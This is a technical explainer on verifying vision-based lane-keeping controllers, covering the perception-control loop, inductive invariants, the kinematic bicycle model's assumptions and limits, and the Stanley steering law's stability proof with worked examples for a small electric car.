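# Verifying Learned Lane-Keeping Controllers: The Lane-Boundary Invariant, the Stanley Steering Law and the Kinematic Bicycle Model

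## What a lane-keeping system does and why it is used as a test case

A lane-keeping system estimates a car's position in its lane and steers to keep the car in that lane. Carmakers sell the function in two main forms. Lane keeping assistance briefly corrects the steering when the car approaches or crosses a lane line, while lane centering assistance steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of the lane. These definitions come from *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), a report by PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator. With either form, the driver keeps watching the road and remains responsible for the driving. The version that researchers study is closer to lane centering but usually has no driver to step in.

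A lane-keeping system commonly finds the lane with a camera and a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules an engineer wrote. Nobody can check that such a network is correct by reading it line by line. This is a problem for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a system always meets a stated requirement. Lane-keeping has become a standard small problem for testing ways around this difficulty.

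### The loop from image to motion

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into four components that run in a cycle. The sensor, here a camera, takes a picture of the road. Perception software uses the picture to compute how far the car is from the lane centre and at what angle it points. A controller turns those numbers into a steering angle. The car then moves according to its dynamics, the equations that link steering and speed to motion, and the camera takes the next picture from the car's new position.

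Engineers call the whole cycle a closed loop. The state is the set of numbers that describe the car at one moment, here its position and heading. The percept is the output of perception: an estimate of the cross-track error (the signed sideways distance from the lane centre) and of the heading error (the angle between the car's direction and the lane's). The state is the truth and the percept is a guess at part of it. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, write one turn of the cycle as a single formula:

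next state = f(x, g(h(s(x, e))))

In a lane-keeping system, the sensor s produces an image from the state x and the environment e, which covers factors such as lighting, road surface and the style of the markings. Perception h produces the percept, the controller g produces the steering angle, and the dynamics f produce the next state. Engineers have good descriptions of f and g, but no complete description of s or of how e affects it. Perception h is a large neural network.

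For example, suppose a small electric car drives at 2.8 m/s, about 10 km/h, along a straight lane 4.0 m wide. Its axles are 1.75 m apart, and its front wheels turn at most 0.61 rad (35 degrees). It gets a new steering command every 0.1 s, so it travels 28 cm between pictures. The centre of its front axle is 0.5 m left of the lane centre, and the car points straight along the lane. With a gain of 0.45 per second, the Stanley controller, a standard steering law, turns the front wheels 4.6 degrees to the right. After 0.1 s, the centre of the axle is 0.478 m from the lane centre, and the car has turned 0.7 degrees toward it.

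If perception gets the side wrong and reports the car 0.5 m to the right when it is 0.5 m to the left, the controller steers 4.6 degrees to the left and the axle ends the step at 0.522 m. Correct percepts soon reverse this two-centimetre drift, but if perception repeats the error at every step, the car is out of its lane after 2.4 seconds. A network's accuracy on single images is not enough to predict which of these happens, because the outcome depends on how the errors follow one another as the car moves. Hsieh and colleagues see an advantage in analysing the whole loop, because that analysis can tolerate an occasional error that would make a proof about the network alone fail.

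### Where a learned part can sit

Many designs use learning for perception and leave the steering to a conventional controller. In the car that Hsieh and colleagues study, a network called LaneNet finds the lane markings and the Stanley controller steers. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026) also uses a network to estimate offset and heading from a single camera. It computes the steering with model predictive control, which repeatedly predicts the car's motion over a short stretch ahead and picks the best steering for it.

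The steering law can also be learned. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) trains a neural network to steer from the output of a lane detector in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Such a network takes in a handful of numbers instead of an image, so it can be far smaller than a perception network, which makes it much easier to verify.

The remaining option is the "end-to-end" design, a single network from image to steering angle, which *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) examines. Its supporters argue that training everything together avoids the errors that build up between separately trained modules. The drawback for anyone attempting a proof is that the network produces no separate percept, such as an estimate of the cross-track error. With a separate perception module, an engineer can compare that estimate with the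 true error and ask how large the difference may safely become.

### Testing and proving

Testing means running the car in chosen conditions, on a road or in a simulator, and observing what happens. It works on complete systems and finds bugs, but it can require an impractical number of kilometres or runs. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that, for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km, a developer would need about 6.62 billion km of test driving to demonstrate a lower rate at 5% significance. Simulated driving costs less, but conditions such as fog vary continuously, and a test campaign can try only finitely many of them. On one of their simulated roads, testing every combination of ten fog strengths at 133 points would take 10^133 runs.

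A proof covers a whole set of conditions. It starts from an unsafe set, which contains the states the car must never reach, and an initial set, which contains the states in which the car may begin. For the small electric car, the unsafe set is every state in which the centre of the front axle is more than 2.0 m from the lane centre. The bodywork would cross the line sooner, so a stricter boundary has to allow for the car's width. The proof must show that no run of the closed loop from any state in the initial set enters the unsafe set.

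One way to do this is to compute the reachable set, which is the set of all states the loop can visit. Computing it exactly is rarely possible, so the software computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the car is safe. If they do overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the car may be unsafe or the larger set may just be too loose. The overestimate grows from step to step, which is one reason many such results hold only for a limited time. In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021), the lane-keeping example covers three steps, or 0.3 s, and the aim is a safety probability of at least 0.80 with 90% confidence.

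A safety proof that uses an inductive invariant has no time limit. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the car cannot leave in a single step of the control loop. By induction, a car that starts in the set never leaves it. If the set also contains no unsafe states, the proof is complete. The set has to restrict the car's heading as well as its position, because a car can be in its lane and still be unable to avoid leaving it. For example, a car with its front axle 1.99 m from the centre, pointing 45 degrees outward, is still in its lane, but even at full steering toward the centre, the axle is 2.04 m from the centre one step later, which is outside the lane.

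Either kind of proof concerns a model, which has to include something in place of the camera. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use a small image generator. They acknowledge that their guarantees hold for the system with the generator in it, and that no formal result connects the generator to the real camera. A test drive uses the real camera but covers only the drive that took place.

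### Why researchers choose lane-keeping

The requirement is easy to state in terms of the car's position, for example "the car stays within 2 m of the lane centre". Hsieh and colleagues point out that a lane is hard to specify in terms of pixel intensities. Paint wears off, shadows fall across it, and no formula over pixel values picks out lane markings in every picture. The correct percept is also easy to obtain for comparison, because a simulator provides the car's exact position. Mitra and colleagues note that an instrumented car in a controlled experiment can supply the same information at greater cost.

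The state is also small. On a straight road at constant speed, the distance along the lane doesn't affect safety, so only the offset and the heading matter. Many verification tools divide the possible states into cells and check them one at a time. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and four give 100 million. Even 10,000 cells can take a lot of computing time when the system uses images. On an emergency-braking problem with two state variables and 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images, Akinwande and colleagues needed 1,043 hours of GPU time to settle every cell. Full driving systems are far larger than this. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most public papers on end-to-end driving offer better benchmark results and added safety mechanisms, and few offer formal guarantees.

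Lane keeping is a useful test case partly because a good controller without any learning already exists. If the loop is provably safe with the Stanley controller and exact knowledge of the state, then a failure that appears after a network is added must come from the network. Hsieh and colleagues start by assuming the loop is safe under those conditions, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) does the same. Researchers would learn much less from a failed proof on a task that no known controller could do safely.

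Lane-keeping systems are already common in new cars. Among the nine manufacturers that supplied data to PARTS, which sell most of the new cars in the United States, 86.3% of model-year 2023 vehicles had lane keeping assistance, up from 1.4% in 2015, and 53.9% had lane centering, up from 0.8%. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires carmakers to fit cars and vans with an emergency lane-keeping system that the driver can override. This requirement has applied to all new cars and vans since July 2024, according to The Sofia Globe's *EU’s new rules on vehicle safety to come into effect* (2024). Drivers mostly leave such systems on. In *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, IIHS, a US road-safety institute, found that lane departure warning and prevention were active in 87% of nearly 2,400 vehicles that owners had brought in for service.

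The measured benefit is modest. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found 5.3% fewer single-vehicle road-departure crashes among vehicles with departure warning and lane keeping assistance, and 4.4% fewer among those that also had lane centering. Departure warning alone made no significant difference. The data recorded which vehicles had the equipment but not whether it was on at the time of the crash.

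Adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another at a safe gap, is one of two other test cases that come up often in the same literature. The state is again small, typically the gap and the speeds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a tool description that uses a car keeping its distance as its example of a closed-loop problem. The car in front complicates verification because, unlike a lane, it moves, and a proof has to assume something about how hard it may brake.

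Aircraft taxiing is nearly the same problem as lane-keeping, with a much wider lane. In the version that Akinwande and colleagues describe, the aircraft rolls at 5 m/s, the state is its sideways position and heading error, and the unsafe set begins 10 m from the runway centreline. A network estimates both state variables from a wing camera's images, and a simple proportional rule sets the steering. Taxiing is the more common test case. In the survey by Mitra and colleagues, five of the nine groups of techniques list taxiing or runway centreline tracking among their case studies, and only one lists lane-keeping. This may be partly because the taxiing network works on images of 8 by 16 pixels, while LaneNet's images have about a thousand times as many. Methods often carry over from one problem to the other, but it is easier to prove safety with 128 grey pixels and a 10 m margin than for a car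 in a 4 m lane.

### What the test case leaves out

Lane-keeping test cases leave out most of driving. The lane-keeping study in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) uses straight roads with no other vehicles, and the basic example of Hsieh and colleagues also uses a straight road. Ghalan and colleagues include bends, but their network only steers, while a separate controller holds the speed at 20 mph. On one of their routes, a conventional path-following program drives the car through two intersections, which the researchers exclude from every measurement.

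Studies usually fix the car's speed, although Miao and colleagues work with a car whose controller also sets throttle and brake. Fixing the speed removes a variable from the state and keeps the equations short, but a result for 2.8 m/s does not automatically hold at 28 m/s, where the car covers ten times the distance between steering commands.

Lane choice is absent for a different reason. The requirement rules it out by defining the unsafe set as everything beyond the boundary of one given lane. A car therefore violates the requirement if it swerves out of its lane to avoid a fallen branch, but not if it hits a stationary lorry while centred in the lane.

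## Choosing the vehicle model: the kinematic bicycle

Engineers know the dynamics f better than any other part of the loop, but they still have to choose equations for it, and a proof covers only those equations. They usually choose the kinematic bicycle model, which describes a car's motion by geometry alone, without masses or forces. Its simplest form requires only one measurement of the car, the distance between the axles.

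### From the no-slip assumption to the equations

*Control Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Samak and Kandhasamy, 2020) lists the simplifications in the kinematic bicycle model. The road is flat, a rigid link of fixed length joins the axles, and the two wheels of each axle act together, so a single wheel at the middle of the axle can replace them. The wheels also roll without slipping, which means that each wheel moves in the direction it points (*Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing*, 2020).

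Let θ be the car's heading and δ the steering angle of the front wheel, both positive to the left, and let L be the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. The rear wheel doesn't steer, so it moves in the direction θ, at a speed v_r. The front wheel moves in the direction θ + δ, at a speed v_f. Now split the front wheel's velocity into a part along the car's body, v_f cos δ, and a part across it, v_f sin δ. The link is rigid, so its two ends can't move closer together or further apart, and the speeds along the body must match:

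v_r = v_f cos δ

The component of the front axle's velocity perpendicular to the car's body, v_f sin δ, rotates the car about the rear axle. The axles are a distance L apart, so the turning rate is v_f sin δ / L. Substituting v_f = v_r / cos δ gives v_r tan δ / L. The same motion therefore has two equivalent forms, depending on whether (x, y) is the position of the front or rear axle.

| | Front-axle form | Rear-axle form |
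|---|---|---|
| Speed along the x axis | v_f cos(θ + δ) | v_r cos θ |
| Sideways speed (along the y axis) | v_f sin(θ + δ) | v_r sin θ |
| Turning rate | v_f sin(δ) / L | v_r tan(δ) / L |

The running example follows its source, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), in using the front-axle form. That paper is an earlier version of the lane-keeping study described above. *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) uses the rear-axle form for a controller that imitates individual drivers, and measures the car's offset at the rear axle too.

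Many control papers track the centre of mass instead. Its velocity makes an angle β with the car's body, where tan β = (l_r / L) tan δ and l_r is the distance from the centre of mass to the rear axle. The turning rate is then v sin β / l_r, where v is the speed of the centre of mass.

### Why the forms must not be mixed

The letter v often appears without a subscript, which makes it easy to mix equations from the two forms. This hardly matters at small steering angles, since the two speeds differ by only 0.3% at 4.6 degrees. At the small electric car's steering limit of 0.61 rad, however, a front-axle speed of 2.8 m/s means a rear-axle speed of only 2.30 m/s. The correct turning rate is 52.5 degrees per second, but putting 2.8 m/s into the rear-axle formula gives 64.1. This mistake overestimates the turning rate by 22% in the situation where a proof depends on the car being able to turn back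 in time.

Mistakes of this kind appear in published papers. The kinematic model in *Towards Safety Assured End-to-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing* (2023) combines the rear-axle sideways speed, v sin θ, with the front-axle turning rate, v sin δ / L, and uses the same v in both. *ZipMPC* (2025) takes the centre of mass as its reference point but divides by l_f, the distance to the front axle, where the derivation gives l_r, the distance to the rear axle. This makes no difference if the centre of mass is midway between the axles, but it would overstate the turning rate by 57% in a Hyundai Azera with l_f = 1.105 m and l_r = 1.738 m.

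### Lane coordinates

On a straight road, it is convenient to put the x axis along the lane centre, so that y is the car's offset and θ its angle to the lane. The percept uses the cross-track error d and the heading error ψ, and in the running example these have the opposite signs: d = −y and ψ = −θ. Both errors are positive to the right while steering is positive to the left, so a positive error calls for positive steering. In these coordinates the front-axle form becomes:

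rate of change of d = v_f sin(ψ − δ)

rate of change of ψ = −v_f sin(δ) / L

On a bend, the direction of the lane changes as the car moves along it. Let κ be the lane's curvature, which is one divided by the bend's radius and is positive for a left-hand bend, and let s be the distance along the lane centre. The equation for d stays the same, and the other two are:

rate of change of s = v_f cos(ψ − δ) / (1 + κd)

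rate of change of ψ = κ × (rate of change of s) − v_f sin(δ) / L

The factor 1 + κd accounts for the shorter path a car takes on the inside of a bend. On a left-hand bend with a radius of 50 m, a car 1 m to the left of the lane centre has d = −1, and the factor is 0.98, so the matching point on the lane centre moves 2% faster than the car. *ZipMPC* uses 1 − κd because its offset is positive to the left. The racing paper omits the factor and subtracts speed times curvature, which is a fair approximation near the lane centre.

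A car whose front axle follows this bend perfectly still has a heading error. The front wheel has to point along the lane while it steers 2.0 degrees left of the body, so the body points 2.0 degrees right of the lane. A safe set defined as "small d and small ψ" has to include this heading error.

### The running example in steps of 0.1 s

The constants describe a Polaris GEM e2, a two-seat electric cart.

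| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_f | Speed of the front axle, held constant | 2.8 m/s |
| L | Wheelbase | 1.75 m |
| ΔT | Time step | 0.1 s |
| δ_max | Steering limit | 0.61 rad (35°) |
| K | Gain of the Stanley controller | 0.45 per second |
| W/2 | Half the lane width | 2.0 m |
| Initial set | Offset and heading at the start | up to 1.2 m and 15° to either side |

Hsieh and colleagues give K without a unit. Its unit must be "per second" because K times a distance, divided by a speed, has to be dimensionless.

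To get from rates of change to steps, they use the Euler method, which multiplies each rate by ΔT and adds the result to the present value. With the constants filled in, a step on a straight road is:

next d = d + 0.28 sin(ψ − δ)

next ψ = ψ − 0.16 sin δ

where 0.28 is the distance in metres that the front axle travels in one step, and 0.16 is that distance divided by the wheelbase.

At the worst corner of the initial set, the front axle is 1.2 m left of the centre and the car points 15 degrees further left, so d = −1.2 and ψ = −0.262 rad. The Stanley controller adds arctan(Kd / v_f), which is −0.191, to ψ and gets δ = −0.452 rad, or 25.9 degrees to the right, which is within the steering limit. Then ψ − δ = 0.191, and d changes by 0.28 × 0.189 = 0.053 m, to −1.147 m. The heading error changes by 0.16 × 0.437 = 0.070 rad, to −0.192 rad, or 11 degrees to the left.

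The car points outward during the whole step, but its front axle moves 5 cm toward the lane centre because the front wheel points inward. The rear axle moves nearly 7 cm away from the centre, from 0.75 m to 0.81 m. A statement such as "the distance to the lane centre never grows" can therefore be true of one axle and false of the other.

The discrete model suits software tools. Hsieh and colleagues write the step as a few lines of C and check it with CBMC, which verifies C code. But such a proof covers only the instants 0, 0.1 s, 0.2 s and so on, not the car's position between them.

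For the small car, simple geometry closes most of this gap. If the steering angle stays constant during a step, the kinematic model moves the front axle along an arc with a radius of at least 3.05 m. A 28 cm piece of such an arc is never more than 3.2 mm from the straight line between its ends. A car that is inside a straight lane at both ends of the step can therefore be at most 3.2 mm outside it during the step.

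The Euler method itself causes a larger error because it moves the axle in its starting direction for the whole step. The actual direction can turn by up to 5.3 degrees during the step, so the computed endpoint can be off by up to 1.3 cm. In the worked example, the exact arc ends 1.137 m from the centre, while the Euler step ends 1.147 m from it. An engineer can allow for this error by adding an unknown displacement of up to 1.3 cm to every step and checking that the invariant still holds.

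Hsieh and colleagues leave continuous-time models to future work and expect them to need nontrivial extensions of existing tools. *Optimal Control for Kinematic Bicycle Model with Continuous-time Safety Guarantees* (2022) avoids the gap between discrete and continuous time, though it plans a path rather than verifying a controller. It uses the rear-axle form of the model, in which the rear wheel's path over time determines the car's speed, heading and steering angle. Constraints on that one smooth curve can therefore cover every moment of the motion.

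### When the tyres slip

A real tyre produces sideways force by slipping a little. Its slip angle is the angle between the direction the tyre points and the direction it moves, and for small angles the force is roughly proportional to it. A dynamic bicycle model includes these forces. In the version that Samak and Kandhasamy derive, the slip angles at the front and rear are:

α_f = δ − β − l_f ω / v

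α_r = −β + l_r ω / v

Here ω is the turning rate. Multiplying each slip angle by a measured stiffness, C_f or C_r, gives the forces F_f and F_r. Their sum equals the car's mass times its sideways acceleration, and l_f F_f − l_r F_r equals the car's rotational inertia times the rate of change of ω. The steering angle determines β and ω immediately in the kinematic model, but in the dynamic model they take time to build up, so they become two more state variables. This multiplies the work for any tool that divides the state space into cells.

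Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, use a limit from their earlier work on when the kinematic model is valid. The lateral acceleration, which is the speed squared divided by the radius of the turn, should stay below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road and g is gravitational acceleration. They simulated a much more detailed car, with body roll, pitch and four separately spinning wheels, on curves of fixed radius and recorded the steering angle it needed. For a given radius, the kinematic model gives the same angle at every speed, so they could see where the two models began to differ.

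At full steering, the small electric car's front axle has a lateral acceleration of 2.6 m/s². This is within the limit if μ is at least 0.52, so the model is fine on dry asphalt but not on snow or ice. With μ = 1, full steering stays within the limit up to 3.9 m/s, which is not far above 2.8 m/s.

Measurements on real cars suggest, however, that the limit is too generous for lane-keeping. In *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026) fitted a Nissan Leaf with a positioning system accurate to 1 cm. Every 0.1 s they started three models from the measured state, fed them the measured steering and speed changes, and compared their predictions for the next five seconds with what the car did. The table gives the root-mean-square sideways error in metres.

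| Test | Kinematic | Linear tyres | Nonlinear tyres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight at 4 m/s | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Circle at 1.5 m/s² | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Circle at 4 m/s² | 1.21 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Circle at 6 m/s² | 2.94 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

At 4 m/s², which is inside the 0.5μg limit on a dry road, the kinematic model is off by more than half the distance from the centre of a 4 m lane to its edge. The real car understeers, meaning it turns less sharply than its front wheels point, and the kinematic model has no term for that. The most detailed model did worse than the linear one in the hardest test. Aertssen and colleagues attribute this partly to tyre parameters they could not identify well enough, and they recommend the linear-tyre model as the best compromise for the driving they tested.

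An older comparison looks more favourable to the kinematic model. Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, drove the Hyundai Azera round a winding track at an average of 13.8 m/s. With time steps of 0.1 s, the average position error after 0.8 s was 0.40 m for the kinematic model and 0.27 m for a linear-tyre model. With steps of 0.2 s, the kinematic error fell to 0.33 m, although longer steps normally reduce accuracy. The Euler method makes every predicted turn slightly too wide, and understeer makes the real car turn wider than the kinematic model predicts, so the two errors partly cancel. This helps prediction but can't support a proof, because nothing guarantees that the errors cancel on another car or at another speed.

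A controller based on the kinematic model also steered the car. In a right turn at up to 6 m/s, the car stayed within 0.15 m of the path. On a weaving path with a wavelength of 100 m and an amplitude of 4 m, its average error was 0.41 m at 10 m/s and 1.08 m at 15 m/s. The weaving path requires a peak lateral acceleration of about 3.6 m/s², again below 0.5g.

These figures don't directly give a margin for an inductive invariant. The invariant needs a bound on the sideways error after one 0.1 s step, and neither study reports one. The nearest figure is an average error of 8 cm after 0.2 s in the Hyundai, but it includes error along the road, and the linear-tyre model was hardly better at 7 cm. The car's satellite positioning also had a standard deviation of 0.4 m in its poorer mode. Getting the bound will require measurements on the car in question.

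A learned correction can also reduce the error. In *Vehicle Prediction Model for Enhanced MPC Path Tracking in Formula Student Driverless* (2026), a kinematic model with a simple correction fitted to driving data predicted a student racing car's motion better than an uncorrected dynamic model. The added accuracy may not justify using such a correction for verification, because it puts a learned part into the only component that had an explicit formula. Kim and colleagues keep the kinematic model as it is and compensate for understeer separately when they deploy the controller.

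### When the steering is late

In the worked step, the front wheels turned instantly to 25.9 degrees right, whatever their previous angle. The discrete model would even allow them to go from full left to full right, a change of 70 degrees, between one step and the next. The controller of Kong and colleagues limits changes in the steering angle to 10 degrees per second, and at that rate a change of 25.9 degrees takes 2.6 seconds.

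A common way to model the delay is a first-order lag, in which the wheels close the gap to the commanded angle δ_c at a rate proportional to what remains of it:

rate of change of δ = (δ_c − δ) / τ

If the time constant τ is 0.4 s, the wheels make 22% of a commanded change in the first 0.1 s and 63% in 0.4 s. If the small car starts from the same corner of the initial set with its wheels straight, they have turned only 5.7 degrees by the end of the first step. The front axle moves nearly 6 cm outward instead of 5 cm inward, and it keeps drifting outward for about 0.3 s, reaching 1.29 m from the centre before it turns back.

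The car stays in its lane in this case, but the proof has changed. Two cars with the same position and heading can now follow different paths if their steering angles differ. The state therefore has to include the steering angle, and the invariant has to restrict three variables instead of two. Aertssen and colleagues advise modelling the steering dynamics at higher lateral accelerations and when the controller turns the steering wheel itself, as it may in a converted production car.

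### Matching the model to the speed

Understeer grows with speed even on gentle bends, so lateral acceleration alone is not a sufficient guide. From the Leaf's published mass, dimensions and tyre stiffnesses, we can calculate how much more steering the linear-tyre model requires in a steady turn than the kinematic model predicts. The ratio of the two steering angles depends on speed but not on how tight the bend is. The middle column shows the tightest turn within the 0.5μg limit on a road with μ = 1.

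| Speed | Tightest turn within 0.5μg | Steering needed, relative to the kinematic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m/s | 1.6 m radius | 1.02 |
| 5 m/s | 5.1 m | 1.06 |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 1.23 |
| 15 m/s | 46 m | 1.52 |
| 28 m/s | 160 m | 2.83 |

The kinematic model is the sensible choice at walking and cycling speeds, where tyre models have numerical problems. Tyre models divide by speed to calculate slip angles, and this breaks down as the car comes to a stop. Aertssen and colleagues avoid the problem by never dividing by less than 3 m/s, so at 2.8 m/s their formula would already use a substitute value instead of the car's actual speed. *An Explicit Discrete-Time Dynamic Vehicle Model with Assured Numerical Stability* (2024) presents a dynamic model that works with 0.1 s time steps and also follows a real car through stop-start driving. It could suit a system that has to work from standstill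 to town speeds.

Above around 10 m/s, the kinematic model is no longer a good basis for a lane-keeping proof, unless the proof allows for a wide range of turning rates at each steering angle. At motorway speed the Leaf needs almost three times the steering that the kinematic model predicts, even on a bend so gentle that passengers barely notice it. The linear-tyre model is the natural replacement, but it adds two state variables and requires measured tyre stiffnesses. Its accuracy is also limited in hard cornering. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) compares four models that include tyre forces and finds that the errors of all four rise with lateral acceleration and behave differently above 0.5g. A car cornering that hard is usually swerving, which few lane-keeping proofs try to cover.

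## The Stanley steering law and its stability proof

The Stanley controller is named after Stanley, the Volkswagen Touareg that a Stanford University team entered in the 2005 Grand Challenge. DARPA, the US defence research agency, organised this 132-mile (212 km) desert race for driverless vehicles. *Autonomous Automobile Trajectory Tracking for Off-Road Driving* (Hoffmann, Tomlin and colleagues, 2007) describes the controller's steering law and proves that, in the kinematic bicycle model, the law brings the car back to its path from any position and heading.

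Stanley drove over rough ground during the race while its software kept revising the path. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that existing steering methods could lack global stability or accuracy, or depend on a smooth surface. Their law controls the direction of the front wheels relative to the path, rather than the direction of the car's body as other methods did.

The bicycle equations show why this helps. The rear axle's offset changes at the rate v_r sin θ, which does not contain the steering angle δ, so steering affects it only after the body has turned. Steering affects the front axle's offset at once because that offset's rate of change contains δ.

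### The formula

In the notation of the running example, the law is:

δ = ψ + arctan(Kd / v_f), if this sum lies between −δ_max and δ_max

δ = δ_max, if the sum is δ_max or more

δ = −δ_max, if the sum is −δ_max or less

The heading error ψ alone would turn the front wheels parallel to the lane. If the car points 10 degrees to the right of the lane, ψ turns the wheels 10 degrees to the left of the body, so they point along the lane. The arctangent term then turns them toward the lane centre by an angle that grows with the cross-track error d. The last two cases describe saturation, in which the formula gives a steering angle beyond the car's limit and the wheels stop at that limit.

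The arctangent also has a geometric meaning. *A review of path following control strategies for autonomous robotic vehicles* (2022) shows that the Stanley law is equivalent to a line-of-sight law, which aims a vehicle at a point on the path some distance ahead. Unless the steering saturates, the front wheel points at the spot on the lane centre that is v_f / K further along, or 6.2 m for the small electric car.

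Because the steering law divides by speed, the spot moves further away as the car goes faster. The table shows the effect for a car 0.5 m from the lane centre, with K = 0.45 per second.

| Speed | Distance to the aiming point | Angle of the front wheel to the lane | Sideways speed toward the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 2.2 m | 12.7° | 0.22 m/s |
| 2.8 m/s | 6.2 m | 4.6° | 0.22 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 22 m | 1.3° | 0.22 m/s |
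| 28 m/s | 62 m | 0.46° | 0.22 m/s |

The wheel angle falls by a factor of almost 30, but the car returns to the centre equally fast. For small errors, K is therefore the fraction of the remaining error that the car removes per second.

### Why the error always shrinks

Hoffmann and colleagues prove global asymptotic stability, which means that both errors tend to zero from every starting offset and heading, and that errors that start small enough stay small. The proof treats saturated and unsaturated steering separately.

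Suppose first that the steering is not saturated. The cross-track error changes at the rate v_f sin(ψ − δ). Substituting the steering law for δ gives:

rate of change of d = v_f sin(ψ − ψ − arctan(Kd / v_f)) = −Kd / √(1 + (Kd / v_f)²)

The heading error cancels, and the right-hand side always has the opposite sign to d, so the front axle moves toward the lane centre whichever way the body points. This cancellation is why the front axle moved inward in the previous section's worked step even though the car pointed outward.

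The equation also limits how fast the error can shrink. The square root is at least 1, so the rate is at most K|d|. The rate is also at most v_f, because the axle's sideways speed can't exceed its total speed. The rate is therefore at most min(K|d|, v_f), and it is always at least about 71% of that limit. Hoffmann and colleagues print an interval for this rate that doesn't match their equation, so anyone who needs the bound should take it from the equation.

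For the small electric car, K|d| is smaller than v_f throughout the lane. At the lane edge K|d| is 0.90 m/s, and the error actually shrinks at 0.86 m/s. The error decays almost exponentially, halving about every 1.5 seconds, and a car that starts 1.2 m from the centre is within 10 cm of it after 5.5 seconds. *A review of path following control strategies for autonomous robotic vehicles* gives a related law, with an arcsine in place of the arctangent, that makes the error shrink at exactly min(K|d|, v_f). A vehicle using this law heads for the path at a right angle whenever it is more than v_f / K away.

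The heading error follows a second equation:

rate of change of ψ = −(v_f / L) sin(ψ + arctan(Kd / v_f))

The heading error may grow at first, because a car that is parallel to the lane but off to one side has to turn toward the centre before it can straighten up. As d approaches zero, the arctangent also goes to zero and the right-hand side of the equation becomes −(v_f / L) sin ψ, which brings the heading back to that of the lane. For the small car, the time constant L / v_f is about 0.6 seconds, so its heading adjusts much faster than its offset.

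### When the wheels reach their limit

When the steering saturates, the cancellation fails and the cross-track error can grow. Suppose the sum of ψ and the arctangent is above δ_max, so the wheels are at full left lock. The car turns left at a constant rate, and ψ falls steadily. The arctangent can't offset this decrease indefinitely because it never exceeds 90 degrees, so the sum must drop below δ_max in finite time. The same argument with the signs reversed covers full right lock.

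The small electric car turns at 52.5 degrees per second at full lock. Even if it starts facing backward, its steering leaves saturation within 4.5 seconds. It stays unsaturated because, at the limit, the car's turning reduces the sum of the heading error and the arctangent term by 0.92 rad per second, while the changing arctangent can add at most 0.17 rad per second.

The result holds for a car that faces exactly backward on the lane centre only because the steering angle is limited. If the wheels could turn through 180 degrees, the formula would turn them all the way round, and the car would reverse its direction of travel without turning its body. A limit of 35 degrees forces the car itself to turn round.

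Stability does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. Suppose the car starts with its front axle 1 m from the lane centre and points directly away from the centre. At full lock, the front axle follows an arc of radius 3.05 m and gets 2.3 m from the centre before it starts to come back, crossing the boundary at 2.0 m. The theorem covers this run, and both errors still tend to zero.

In the running example, the steering never saturates on any run from the initial set, because the sum is 25.9 degrees at the set's worst corner and the limit is 35. The front axle therefore never gets further from the centre than it was at the start, which is at most 1.2 m. This proves the lane requirement for a car on a straight road with perfect percepts and continuously updated steering. Separate arguments are needed for a car that updates its steering every 0.1 s and for one with an imperfect camera.

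The proof assumes that the wheels reach the commanded angle immediately. In the earlier example with a 0.4 s steering lag, the front axle drifted from 1.2 m to 1.29 m before it turned back, an increase that the equation for d rules out. Bends affect the proof less because the equation for d still holds there, although a tight bend leaves less spare steering angle.

### Additions for the real car

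Stanley's steering column had inertia, commands reached the wheels after a variable delay, and the tyres slipped. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore added four terms to the formula:

δ = ψ − ψ_ss + arctan(Kd / (k_soft + v_f)) + k_yaw (r − r_path) + k_steer (δ_previous − δ_latest)

Here r is the car's measured turning rate and r_path is the rate the path requires, both positive to the right. The last two angles are successive measurements of the front wheels' angle. The steering limit applies to the result.

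| Addition | Purpose | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw damping, k_yaw (r − r_path) | Opposes turning that the path does not call for, which matters more as speed rises | The turning rate enters the law, so ψ no longer cancels |
| Steering damping, k_steer (δ_previous − δ_latest) | Counters overshoot from delay and from the steering column's inertia | The state must include earlier steering angles |
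| Yaw setpoint, ψ_ss | Points the front wheels further into a bend, to make up for tyre slip | Without slip, it would hold the car off the path on bends |
| Softening constant, k_soft | Keeps the arctangent from overreacting at low speed | It weakens the gain, but ψ still cancels |

The yaw setpoint is proportional to speed times r_path, with a constant that depends on the car's mass and tyre stiffness. The setpoint is zero on a straight road.

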